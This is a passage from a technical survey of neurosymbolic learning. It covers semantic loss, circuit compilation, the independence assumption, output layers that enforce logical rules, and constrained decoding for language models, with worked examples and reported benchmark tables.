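(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C)

The four clauses, one in each pair of brackets, have probabilities of 0.784, 0.86, 0.93 and 0.98. Multiplying them gives 0.615, which is wrong, because the clauses share variables and so are not independent. A compiler can rewrite the rule by considering separately what happens when A is true and when it is false:

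(A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C)))

The program can now replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, and work outwards from the innermost brackets.

1. B without C has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and C without B has 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Together they make 0.26.
2. Combining that with "not A" gives 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.078.
3. A without B or C has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504.
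4. The total is 0.504 + 0.078 = 0.582, so the loss is 0.54.

This arithmetic is correct because the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Decomposable means that the parts joined by an "and" never share a variable, so their probabilities can be multiplied as long as the outputs are independent. Deterministic means that the alternatives joined by an "or" can never both be true, so adding their probabilities counts no assignment twice. The plain formula A ∨ B is not deterministic, and adding the probabilities of A and B would give 0.9 instead of the correct 0.76.

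A second pass through the circuit, from the result back to the inputs, gives the derivative of the result with respect to each network output. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. The same circuit can be reused while the rule stays the same, because only the probabilities change from one example to the next. For "exactly one of n", a circuit reduces the work from about n² steps to about n.

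The difficulty is then the size of the circuit, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the constraint (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*). Compilation works well when the same subproblem keeps recurring, because the circuit needs to store it only once. "Exactly one of n" is an ideal case, because as the compiler goes through the variables in order, it needs to track only whether one of them has been true so far. For a path across a grid, it must track which loose ends of path segments are already connected, since the permitted next steps depend on this, and the number of possibilities grows rapidly with the width of the grid. Specialised compilers can handle small grids like the one in the 2018 experiment, but not large ones.

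*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes KLay, which rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once. This speeds up each training step, but the circuit still has to be built and fit in memory.

A suitable circuit has other uses, such as building output layers that guarantee a valid answer. Ahmed and colleagues also use circuits to add a second penalty to the semantic loss, which is zero for any distribution confined to valid outputs, even one spread evenly over thousands of them. This penalty, neuro-symbolic entropy, measures how uncertain the network is among the valid outputs alone, and training reduces it. A penalty on uncertainty across all outputs could make the network more confident in an invalid one.

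### What independent outputs cannot express

A designer sometimes wants a network to remain uncertain. Suppose a camera sees a traffic light through glare. Exactly one of red and green is on, but the picture doesn't show which, so the sensible probabilities are 0.5 for "only red" and 0.5 for "only green".

A network with two independent outputs cannot represent that belief. Setting both outputs to 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including "both on" and "both off", so the rule holds with probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

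Training will usually end up near one of the two solutions. If the outputs are r and g, the probability of the rule is r(1 − g) + g(1 − r), and its slope for r is 1 − 2g. At exactly 0.5 and 0.5, both slopes are zero. But if r is 0.51 and g is 0.49, the slope is slightly positive for r and slightly negative for g, so training raises r and lowers g. This makes both slopes steeper, and r and g keep moving apart until the network is almost certain of red. Starting from 0.49 and 0.51, it would become almost certain of green, though nothing in the picture supports either conclusion. It is also hard to correct the network later, because any route from one solution to the other passes through a point where the loss is at least 0.69.

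van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version of this result. With independent outputs, the semantic loss is zero only if some of the outputs are exactly 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee the rule, whatever the other variables turn out to be. In the driving example, the network can remain unsure about the pedestrian if it is certain that there is a red light and that the car stops. It can never be unsure about "stop" without some loss, even when it honestly cannot tell whether the light is red. In the digit-addition task, the solutions with zero loss are isolated points with no path of equally good solutions between them, which makes them harder for gradient descent to find.

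Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disagreed in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They tested the rule that at most one of two lights is on, using pictures of a handwritten 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Each of the 3,200 training pairs was labelled as obeying or breaking the rule, and the loss also penalised giving the rule a high probability on pairs that broke it. Two independent networks learned to recognise the individual lights almost perfectly. When the pairs that broke the rule were left out, the networks predicted "both off" for every input. Faronius and Dos Martires concluded that the arbitrary certainty came from using the loss without negative examples, which they considered a departure from its original form.

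That argument depends on what the rule is for. Xu and colleagues' 2018 definition has no term for negative examples. A rule that is true of every input, such as "exactly one digit is in this picture", doesn't produce any. Negative examples exist when the label varies between inputs, such as when it indicates whether two lights obey a rule or gives the sum of two digits.

Even then, independent outputs may not be enough. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied with a task in which the network sees two pictures of digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label says whether the digits differ. The data included both kinds of pair. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, but 11 read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The labels are equally consistent with both readings, so a network should give each reading a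 probability of 0.5. Independent outputs cannot do that and still predict the label. The earlier test with two lights could not reveal this problem because its labels determined what each picture showed.

The experiments suggest that assuming independence does little harm when the labels and rules allow only one answer, but prevents a network from representing its uncertainty when they allow several.

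Giving the network a separate output for every combination of values would require 2ⁿ outputs for n variables, and it may not solve the problem. When Faronius and Dos Martires trained one network with four outputs, one for each combination of the two lights, a single output received most of the probability for every pair that obeyed the rule. The network in the 2025 reply kept both readings of the digits at 0.5 only because the researchers replaced the semantic loss with one that favors equal probabilities on all permitted combinations. Its outputs reflect the uncertainty, but they still don't identify which digit is which.

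*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), describes a system that produces its symbols through a series of steps. Within each step it treats the symbols as independent, which keeps the calculation manageable, but the series as a whole can represent dependencies between them. The system reached the best accuracy among systems of its kind on tasks that included path planning and rule-based driving, though it needs several steps where an ordinary network needs one.

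### Splitting the rule into parts

Other researchers keep the independent outputs and look for a faster way to calculate the loss. The simplest method computes the probability of each clause exactly and multiplies the results, as if the clauses were independent. For "exactly one of three", that gave 0.615 instead of 0.582. In larger problems, the clauses can push the network towards conflicting outputs. The rule for a Sudoku row may push a cell towards 3 while the rule for its column pushes it towards 4.

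*Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) starts from this approximation and corrects its largest errors during training. At regular intervals, the program uses the network's current outputs to compute the mutual information between each pair of clauses that share a variable. Mutual information measures how strongly two events depend on each other, and is zero if they are independent. The program then joins the most dependent pairs into larger circuits and resumes training. In the example with three variables, the most dependent pair is "at least one is true" and "A and B are not both true". Their exact joint probability is 0.644, and multiplying it by the probabilities of the other two clauses gives 0.587, which removes most of the error.

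The researchers compared three versions of the same network on three tasks: finding the route with the lowest total weight on a 12-by-12 Warcraft map, pairing neighbouring digits in a 10-by-10 grid with the lowest total weight, and filling in ten missing Sudoku cells. The table shows the percentage of test examples on which the whole output was correct.

| Training | Warcraft routes | Digit pairing | Sudoku |
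|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 44.8 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| Clauses multiplied | 50.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| Semantic strengthening | 61.2 | 15.5 | 28.0 |

Training took between two and seven seconds per step. The method is approximate because it joins only as many clauses as time allows and treats the rest as independent. These tasks were too large for an exact semantic loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by approximating. Semantic strengthening is also still a soft penalty, and more than a quarter of the Warcraft routes were invalid even when it was used.

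### Rounding the outputs first

Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, round every output to 0 or 1 and check which clauses the rounded values satisfy, instead of computing a probability. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the method computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. This technique, called the straight-through estimator, was already common for training networks whose weights are only 0 or 1.

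The loss has three parts. The first raises or lowers an output when the known facts and a single clause force its value. The second changes outputs that appear in violated clauses, and the third strengthens the current values of outputs that appear in satisfied clauses. Only the first is a sound deduction, while the other two are rules of thumb and can conflict.

In the driving example, the rule consists of three clauses: a pedestrian means stop, a red light means stop, and stopping means there is a pedestrian or a red light. The outputs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 round to no pedestrian, a red light and no stop, which violates only the second clause. That clause pushes "stop" up, but the two satisfied clauses also contain "stop", and each pushes it down by the same amount. The net effect lowers "stop", whereas the semantic loss raises it. If an annotation confirms that the light is red, the deduction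 part outweighs the others and "stop" rises.

The method gains speed because it handles each clause separately and can process many examples at once on a graphics processor. The researchers trained networks for one pass through the digit-addition data, then measured how well the networks read single digits. NeurASP, one of the systems in the comparison, calls a logic solver during training.

| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
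|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.4% in 2,565 s | 97.6% in 22,699 s | over 24 hours |
| NeurASP | 97.9% in 292 s | 97.9% in 1,682 s | over 24 hours |
| Straight-through estimator | 97.5% in 22 s | 98.1% in 92 s | 97.8% in 402 s |

The gap with DeepProbLog is more than a hundredfold, but the advantage over the semantic loss in general is smaller, because DeepProbLog built circuits for every training example, while a system with one fixed rule can compile that rule once.

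Yang and colleagues also trained a network on Sudoku puzzles without their solutions, using only the rules. It solved 93.7% of test puzzles, compared with 66.5% for NeurASP, and trained 16 times faster. Both accuracies depend on filling in one cell at a time, starting with the cell predicted with the highest confidence. When the network filled in every cell at once, it solved only 2.4% of the puzzles.

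### Sampling and learned inference

A program can also estimate the probability of a rule by drawing random outputs and counting how many satisfy it. This works badly when valid outputs are rare. A network that has not yet learned Sudoku will almost never produce a valid grid by chance, so it learns nothing from the samples. Near the end of training, the samples rarely include any of the remaining violations. REINFORCE, the standard way to get a gradient from samples, also gives estimates that vary widely from one batch of samples to the next. Marra and colleagues describe two improvements. IndeCateR reduces this variation when the outputs are independent. EXAL samples only assignments that fit the label and weights them by the probabilities the network gives them.

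A-NeSI replaces the symbolic calculation with a second neural network, trained on simulated cases to predict the calculation's result. Each query is then fast, but any error in the second network carries over into the training of the first.

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) removes the need to compute a gradient through the logic. Suppose that a driving picture has the label "stop", and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9. The label means that at least one must be true, and the network gives that a probability of 0.92. Taking the label into account raises the two probabilities to 0.2/0.92 = 0.217 and 0.9/0.92 = 0.978. The method then trains the network towards these corrected values as if they were annotations. When the correction is exact, this gives the same gradient as minimising the negative logarithm of the label's probability. An approximate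 correction can come from any program that can estimate the corrected values, even one without usable gradients.

Seibt and colleagues tried two such programs. The first, belief propagation, passes probabilities between neighbouring parts of a problem and is exact when their connections contain no loops. The second, a kind of approximate Bayesian computation, draws random assignments and weights each one by the share of the smaller rules it satisfies. An almost valid Sudoku grid then still provides some guidance, but the result is no longer based on the probability that the whole rule holds.

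The researchers compared these with other methods on three tasks: adding two 15-digit numbers written as images, deciding whether a 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku, and finding the route with the lowest total weight on Warcraft maps. I-MLE, one of the other methods, repeatedly changes the network's scores slightly, runs a solver to find the best assignment, and estimates a gradient from how the assignments change. The table gives test accuracy, with training time in minutes in brackets.

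| Method | 15-digit addition | 9-by-9 Sudoku | 12-by-12 maps | 30-by-30 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with compiled circuits | timed out | timed out | 78.2% | timed out |
| A-NeSI | 55.9% (58) | 59.2% (73) | 99.0% (439) | 67.6% (1,597) |
| EXAL | 62.6% (42) | not applicable | 94.2% (11) | 80.9% (84) |
| I-MLE | not tested | not applicable | 95.3% (27) | 93.4% (228) |
| EM-NeSy, belief propagation | 74.9% (2) | failed to learn | not tested | not tested |
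| EM-NeSy, weighted samples | not tested | 53.3% (8) | 98.8% (7) | 69.6% (8) |

Some of the figures for EXAL and the exact methods come from earlier papers, and the EXAL times on the maps come from a different machine. The approximate methods' map results are also not comparable with those for networks that mark the route directly, because the approximate methods were tested on a version of the task in which the network estimates how hard each kind of terrain is to cross and a path-finding program works out the route.

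In the addition task, the exact method that relied on compilation timed out, but belief propagation, which is also exact, finished in two minutes. The sum may therefore still be possible to compute when the circuit is too large. Sudoku is harder because its rows, columns and boxes overlap in many loops. The best result on the 9-by-9 grids was 59.2%, and random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no answers right, so the network had learned little. On 4-by-4 grids, the exact semantic loss reached 86.7%. The weighted samples came within half a point of that after 1.4 minutes of training, and A-NeSI scored 87.2% after 46 minutes.

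On the largest maps, the weighted samples took only eight minutes, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points between runs. A-NeSI's standard deviation was 37 points. I-MLE took almost four hours, but its standard deviation was less than one point.

None of these estimates comes with a limit on its error, but Marra and colleagues describe methods that provide one. DPNL searches the possible assignments branch by branch and skips the rest of a branch once the outcome is settled, so it doesn't need to store a complete circuit. A variant, ApproxDPNL, can stop early and return lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact probability. How long the bounds take to become tight enough to be useful depends on how much of the search the rule's structure lets ApproxDPNL skip.

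## Output layers that guarantee a rule is obeyed

Penalties reduce violations but do not rule them out. Hard enforcement instead builds the rule into the system's last step. Researchers have designed this step in four main ways, which do not always produce the same replacement when the network's answer breaks the rule.

The driving example can test all of them. Its outputs of 0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop" break the rule when rounded.

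### Raising one score to match another

The simplest rule has the form "if A, then B", such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish". A classifier usually reports a class when its score passes some threshold, so the rule holds at every threshold as long as B's score is never below A's. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, achieved this with a final layer that keeps A's score and gives B the larger of the two. If h(A) and h(B) are the network's scores, the outputs are

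A: h(A)

B: max(h(A), h(B))

C-HMCNN gives each class the highest score among itself and all its subclasses. If "shark" scores 0.3 and "fish" scores 0.1, both outputs become 0.3. A graphics processor can compute this for every class at once.

With this layer, the usual loss can train the network in the wrong direction. Suppose the picture shows a fish that is not a shark, and the output for "fish" is now the shark score. The slope of the loss is −1.9 for the network's shark score and zero for its fish score. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the shark score and leaves the fish score unchanged. The problem grows with the number of general classes above a specific one. If ten general classes apply to the picture and all take their score from a subclass that does not apply, the usual loss lowers that subclass's score only when it is above 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz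 therefore changed the loss so that a correct class can take a subclass's score only if the subclass is also correct. In the fish example, the slopes become 1.4 for "shark" and −10 for "fish", so training lowers the shark score and raises the fish score.

C-HMCNN was tested on 20 datasets, 16 of them about gene functions, with up to about 4,000 classes. It scored highest on 17. A further comparison on eight of the gene datasets separated the effects of the layer and the loss. A network corrected only after training, by lowering the scores of specific classes to match those of general ones, had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.225, where 1 is perfect. Training with the layer and the ordinary loss raised this to 0.237, and the new loss raised it to 0.241. Most of the improvement therefore came from the layer. However, the two kinds of correction also move scores in opposite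 directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the layer during training.

### Rules with several conditions

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* extends the method to rules with several conditions, some of them negative. For example, if a medical image shows the abdomen but not its middle or upper part, then it shows the lower abdomen. A rule's value is the smallest of the scores of the classes it requires and one minus the scores of the classes it excludes. The output for a class is the largest of its own score and the values of all the rules that imply it. The extended system is called CCN, for coherent-by-construction network.

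The driving rule fits this form as three separate rules:

- pedestrian → stop
- red light → stop
- stop ∧ ¬pedestrian → red light

The layer's outputs are then

pedestrian = 0.2

stop = max(0.3, 0.2, 0.9) = 0.9

red light = max(0.9, min(0.3, 0.8), min(0.2, 0.8)) = 0.9

and the system reports no pedestrian, a red light and a stop. The last term for "red light" comes from chaining the first rule to the third, which gives "if there is a pedestrian and no pedestrian, there is a red light". That premise is impossible in Boolean logic, but fuzzy scores can give it a value of up to 0.5, and the third rule could fail if the layer left the term out.

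A designer could also have written the third rule as "stop ∧ ¬red light → pedestrian", which is the same formula in Boolean logic. The layer cannot use both versions. It must compute a class's final score before any rule uses the negation of that class, and with both versions it would need the final score for "pedestrian" before the one for "red light", and vice versa. Logicians call a set of rules stratified if the classes can be ordered to meet this requirement. For stratified rules, the layer provably adds the smallest set of classes that makes the network's output consistent, in time that grows linearly with the number of rules. Without stratification, there may be several smallest sets or none, and finding one can take exponential time.

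CCN can add classes to the network's output but cannot remove them, so it cannot enforce an exclusion such as "nothing is both a car and a pedestrian" when the network has predicted both. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction with a layer that accepts any propositional formula and applies several inference rules to the network's scores. Like the earlier systems, it adapts the training loss to the layer. On 19 real datasets, including one from autonomous driving, CCN+ outperformed its purely neural counterparts and the best earlier systems.

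### Choosing among alternatives

A list of requirements joined by "and" is easy to build into a network's output. For instance, if x must be at least 2, the layer can pass the raw output through a function g that never goes below zero, and add 2. Requirements joined by "or" are harder. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) handles them by rewriting the whole rule in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives that each contain only requirements joined by "and". It then gives each alternative its own version of the output layer.

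Take the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2". With z as the network's raw output, the two versions are

g(z) + 2 and −g(−z) − 2

Hoernle and colleagues used the softplus function, g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). A raw output of 0.5 becomes 2.97 in the first version and −2.47 in the second. Both values are permitted, so the rule holds whichever one the system selects.

The choice is itself something the system learns. A hidden variable k stands for the alternative in use, and training adjusts a probability w(k) for each one. If hₖ is the version of the layer for alternative k, the loss for a training example x is

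−Σₖ w(k) [ log p(hₖ(x) | k) + log p(k) − log w(k) ]

The first term in the brackets measures how well alternative k accounts for the example. The other two keep the choice close to p(k), the probabilities the designer assumes at the start.

The driving rule has three alternatives: no pedestrian, no red light and go; a pedestrian and stop; or a red light and stop. The second and third each leave one variable for the network to fill in. If the system chose the third alternative here, "red light" and "stop" would be true by construction, and the network's output of 0.2 would make "pedestrian" false. The choice of alternative depends on what the selector has learned, so the three original outputs do not determine it.

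MultiplexNet accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear comparisons between numbers, such as (x + y ≥ z) ∧ (z > 5 ∨ z < 3), whereas the 2018 semantic loss handles only Boolean variables. However, the loss above contains a term for each alternative, and a rule made of 20 requirements of the form "a or b", each with its own two variables, has 2²⁰ alternatives, or more than a million. Daniele and colleagues consider the approach hard to scale for this reason.

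In one experiment by Hoernle and colleagues, the data lay in six rectangular clusters and the rule confined them to eight larger boxes, so the network still had much to learn about where within the boxes the data lay. Every sample from MultiplexNet fell inside the boxes by construction. The model also reached a higher likelihood on unseen data than the methods it was compared with, and did so faster.

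### Renormalising over the permitted outputs

Probability theory has a standard way to take account of a known fact, which is to discard every possibility that conflicts with it and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned this into an output layer. For an input x and a complete assignment y, the layer computes

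p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network gives to y. The factor c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q × c over all assignments. In the driving example, with independent outputs, Z is the 0.332 from the semantic loss.

| Satisfying assignment | Network's probability | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| no pedestrian, no red light, go | 0.056 | 0.17 |
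| no pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.216 | 0.65 |
| pedestrian, no red light, stop | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.054 | 0.16 |

The probability of "stop" rises from 0.3 to 0.83, because three of the four permitted assignments include it and those three have most of the weight. The probability of "red light" falls from 0.9 to 0.81, because the low initial probability of "stop" now counts as weak evidence against a red light.

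The system then reports the most likely complete assignment, here a red light, no pedestrian and a stop. Rounding each probability separately could break the rule, even after renormalising. For example, if exactly one of three classes must apply and each has a probability of one third, all three round to zero and no class is selected.

Training maximises the renormalised probability of the correct answer. If that answer is the second row, the loss is −log 0.65 = 0.43, which equals the ordinary loss, −log 0.216 = 1.53, minus the semantic loss of 1.10. Unlike the semantic loss, this loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs, so it gives the network no incentive to move probability from forbidden outputs to permitted ones. A network trained this way may often violate the rule if someone later removes the layer.

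The layer also helps with the traffic light seen through glare. If the network gives red and green independent probabilities of 0.5, renormalising removes "both on" and "both off" and leaves 0.5 each for "only red" and "only green". Independent outputs could not express this distribution by themselves. Even after renormalising, they cannot represent every pattern of dependence among permitted answers, so Ahmed and colleagues let q be a richer distribution. They build it as a circuit that mixes several simpler distributions, with weights the network sets for each input.

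The layer accepts any propositional formula over the outputs, and the formula may also refer to discrete inputs. In one task, a predicted path could use only connections present in the input graph. The rule must first be compiled into a circuit like those used for the semantic loss, and the two circuits must divide the variables in compatible ways so that the program can multiply them. Computing Z then takes time linear in the size of the product circuit. The layer can't be used if the rule's circuit is too large to build.

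Ahmed and colleagues compared methods on six criteria, including whether a layer produces proper probabilities, accepts general formulas and runs efficiently. CCN failed on probabilities and general formulas, MultiplexNet failed on efficiency, and their own layer met all six criteria. On hierarchical classification, path-finding and preference learning, their layer was more accurate than the competing neurosymbolic methods, and all its predictions obeyed the rules.

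### Repairing the answer with a solver

The fourth approach leaves the network as it is and hands its answer to a solver, which looks for the nearest permitted one. Buleshnyi and colleagues define the repair of an answer ŷ as the assignment y that satisfies the rule and minimises

|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ|

For Boolean outputs, this is the number of values that the repair flips. Their program finds the minimum with RC2, a solver for maximum satisfiability problems. The rule is a requirement that the solver must meet. Each of the network's answers is a requirement that it may break for a penalty, and it looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. For real-valued outputs they use Z3, a solver that also handles arithmetic, so the rules can include linear inequalities and refer to the inputs.

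In the driving example, counting flips leads to a tie, because changing "stop" to true and changing "red light" to false each take one flip. The network's probabilities can break the tie if each flip is weighted by the logarithm of the odds in favour of the original value. Flipping "stop" then has a weight of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and flipping "red light" has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

| Permitted answer | Flips | Weighted cost |
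|---|---|---|
| no pedestrian, no red light, go | 1 | 2.20 |
| no pedestrian, red light, stop | 1 | 0.85 |
| pedestrian, no red light, stop | 3 | 4.43 |
| pedestrian, red light, stop | 2 | 2.23 |

The repair changes "stop". With these weights, the repair with the lowest total weight is always the most probable permitted assignment under independent outputs, so the solver gives the same answer as a semantic probabilistic layer would with independent outputs. The solver doesn't need a circuit, but it also doesn't compute Z, so it can't give the answer's probability. A circuit requires its heavy computation only once, whereas the solver must solve a new problem for every input, and in the worst case the time for each grows exponentially with the number of variables. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' tests, exact repair at prediction time did better than correction layers that rely on differentiable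 rules of thumb.

A solver of this kind provides no gradient, so the repair usually has no influence on the network's training. NESTER is an exception described in a 2022 survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues. It passes the network's outputs through a constraint program, which can enforce hard and soft constraints on categories and numbers, and the network and program train together by gradient descent.

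Daniele and colleagues kept the idea of a smallest correction but gave up exactness for speed. Their algorithm, iterative local refinement, computes the formula's fuzzy value from its parts upwards, then works back down, making the smallest change at each connective that would bring the value to a chosen target. Suppose the target is 1 and the driving rule consists of three clauses under Gödel logic. The clause "no red light, or stop" has the value max(0.1, 0.3), so the smallest correction raises "stop" to 1. For "no pedestrian, or stop", the algorithm lowers "pedestrian" to 0, and for "no stop, or a pedestrian, or a red light", it raises "red light" to 1. One pass produces a valid answer. When clauses require different changes to the same variable, the algorithm needs a rule of thumb to choose between them, and it can get stuck or alternate between two answers. It is differentiable and usually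 converges within a few passes, but it does not guarantee that the rule will hold. Daniele and colleagues note that finding the exact smallest correction is NP-complete for common fuzzy logics such as the product. They regard C-HMCNN as a special case in which the rules are simple enough for a formula to give the smallest correction directly.

### Bounds on numerical outputs

Many engineering requirements set limits on numbers, and these limits can change with the input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, enforce several linear limits at once with a formula instead of a solver. If f(x) is the network's output and the limits are l(x) ≤ A(x)f(x) ≤ u(x), the layer returns

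f(x) + A(x)⁺ [ max(l(x) − A(x)f(x), 0) − max(A(x)f(x) − u(x), 0) ]

where A(x) is a matrix with one row per pair of limits and A(x)⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which converts a correction to the limited quantities into a correction to the outputs. If the first output must be at least as large as the second, for instance, the layer changes 3 and 5 to 4 and 4. The formula works only if some output meets all the limits and no row of A(x) is a combination of the others, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Min and Azizan also proved a universal approximation theorem. If a class of networks can approximate every function in some family as closely as desired, then, under mild conditions, the same networks with this layer can approximate every function in the family that respects the limits. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In a test where the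 output had to avoid certain regions, HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16 and no violations, against errors of 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty.

### What the guarantee covers

All the exact methods guarantee that the final outputs satisfy the formula as written, for every input. They require only that each input has at least one permitted output, since otherwise Z is zero and a solver has no solution to return. They don't check whether the formula is true, so they enforce a false rule as strictly as a true one.

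The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the outputs are correct. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car and there is no red light. The network gives "pedestrian" 0.3, "red light" 0.1 and "stop" 0.6. It is right about stopping and about the light, but it has missed the pedestrian. Stopping without a reason breaks the rule, so every method has to change at least one output.

| Method | Pedestrian | Red light | Action |
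|---|---|---|---|
| CCN, with "stop ∧ ¬pedestrian → red light" | no | yes | stop |
| CCN, with "stop ∧ ¬red light → pedestrian" | yes | no | stop |
| Renormalising, with independent outputs | no | no | go |
| Solver, with weighted flips | no | no | go |

All four answers obey the rule, but only the second is correct. The first stops the car for a red light that isn't there. The last two reverse the network's correct decision to stop, because its confidence was higher that the road was clear than that the car should stop. Choosing the answer with the fewest flips, without weighting them, would not help, because three permitted answers are each one flip away. MultiplexNet could give any of the three, depending on which alternative it had learned to choose.

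None of these layers can check whether the "pedestrian" output corresponds to people in the street. Marconato and colleagues raise the same problem for formal verification. A designer might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true, but the proof offers little protection if the network has learned to use that symbol for something else.

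## Constraints on text produced by language models

Layers such as CCN act on a fixed set of outputs that a network computes all at once. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the text so far, and a program draws the next token from these probabilities. Researchers call such models autoregressive. Most constraints concern the whole text, so a program that enforces them during writing has to act before the text is complete.

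### From a rule to an automaton

The usual approach turns the constraint into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as tokens arrive. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) gives the example of a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold". Three states are enough: nothing matched yet, the last token was "gets", and the phrase has appeared. From the second state, "cold" leads to the third, another "gets" keeps the automaton in the second, and any other token returns it to the first. No token leads out of the third state, and a text is acceptable only if it ends there.

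While the model writes, a program keeps track of the state. Before each step, it sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to an acceptable ending to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is called masking. If the text must contain "gets cold", the mask prevents the text from ending until the phrase has appeared. If the text also has a maximum length, the mask forces the phrase when there is just enough room left for it.

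The designer can forbid the phrase instead by swapping the acceptable and unacceptable states. The mask then removes "cold" whenever the last token was "gets". The program can impose two constraints at once by combining their automata into one that has a state for each pair of their states. A required phrase of n tokens needs only about n states, but the automaton grows exponentially for some constraints.

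Grammars for programming languages allow brackets inside brackets to any depth, and no fixed number of states can record every possible depth. *Grammar-constrained decoding*, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes it, therefore uses an incremental parser, which takes the unfinished text and the grammar and returns the tokens allowed next.

People write grammars in characters, but models write in tokens. If the vocabulary contains "f", "oo" and "foo", a model can write "foo" as one token or two. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) uses a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, to convert token sequences into characters. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that misalignment between tokens and grammar symbols can also significantly reduce accuracy on the task itself.

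### How masking distorts the output

A mask depends on whether a valid ending exists, but not on how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a text can begin with token A or token B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but after A it would produce a valid ending only 1% of the time. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and after B it would produce a valid ending 90% of the time.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share with masking | Share with exact conditioning |
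|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 91% |

If a language model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and the text that follows is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, masking leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged because both can lead to a valid text. It then forces the text after A into one of its rare valid endings. Exact conditioning instead renormalises over the valid texts, as a semantic probabilistic layer does over permitted outputs. Valid texts beginning with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those beginning with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A should come first with probability 1/11.

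*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with a grammar that permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and every string that starts with 1. If the model chooses each digit with equal probability, every permitted string should appear 1/17 of the time. Masking instead produces 00000 half the time, because the grammar permits only zeros after an initial 0.

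Masking can distort ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". Guidance, a masking tool, produced unrelated words followed by the phrase. A method that estimated how likely each token was to lead to the phrase produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Why exact conditioning is intractable

Exact conditioning multiplies the model's probability for each token by a second factor:

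p(token | text so far, constraint) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(constraint | text so far, token)

The second factor is the probability that the unconstrained model's continuation would satisfy the constraint. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all valid texts.

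Computing that factor means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. When outputs are independent, a circuit avoids enumerating every possibility by solving each repeated subproblem once. In an autoregressive model, the probability of "park" depends on every earlier word, so two beginnings that leave the automaton in the same state still need separate calculations. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) points out that computing the probability of even a single output variable is #P-hard in such a model. The difficulty therefore comes from the model's distribution and remains even when the constraint is trivial.

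Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by generating complete texts and discarding the invalid ones. It is exact, but it would discard nine out of ten texts in the example with A and B, and it might never finish if the model rarely satisfies the constraint by chance.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

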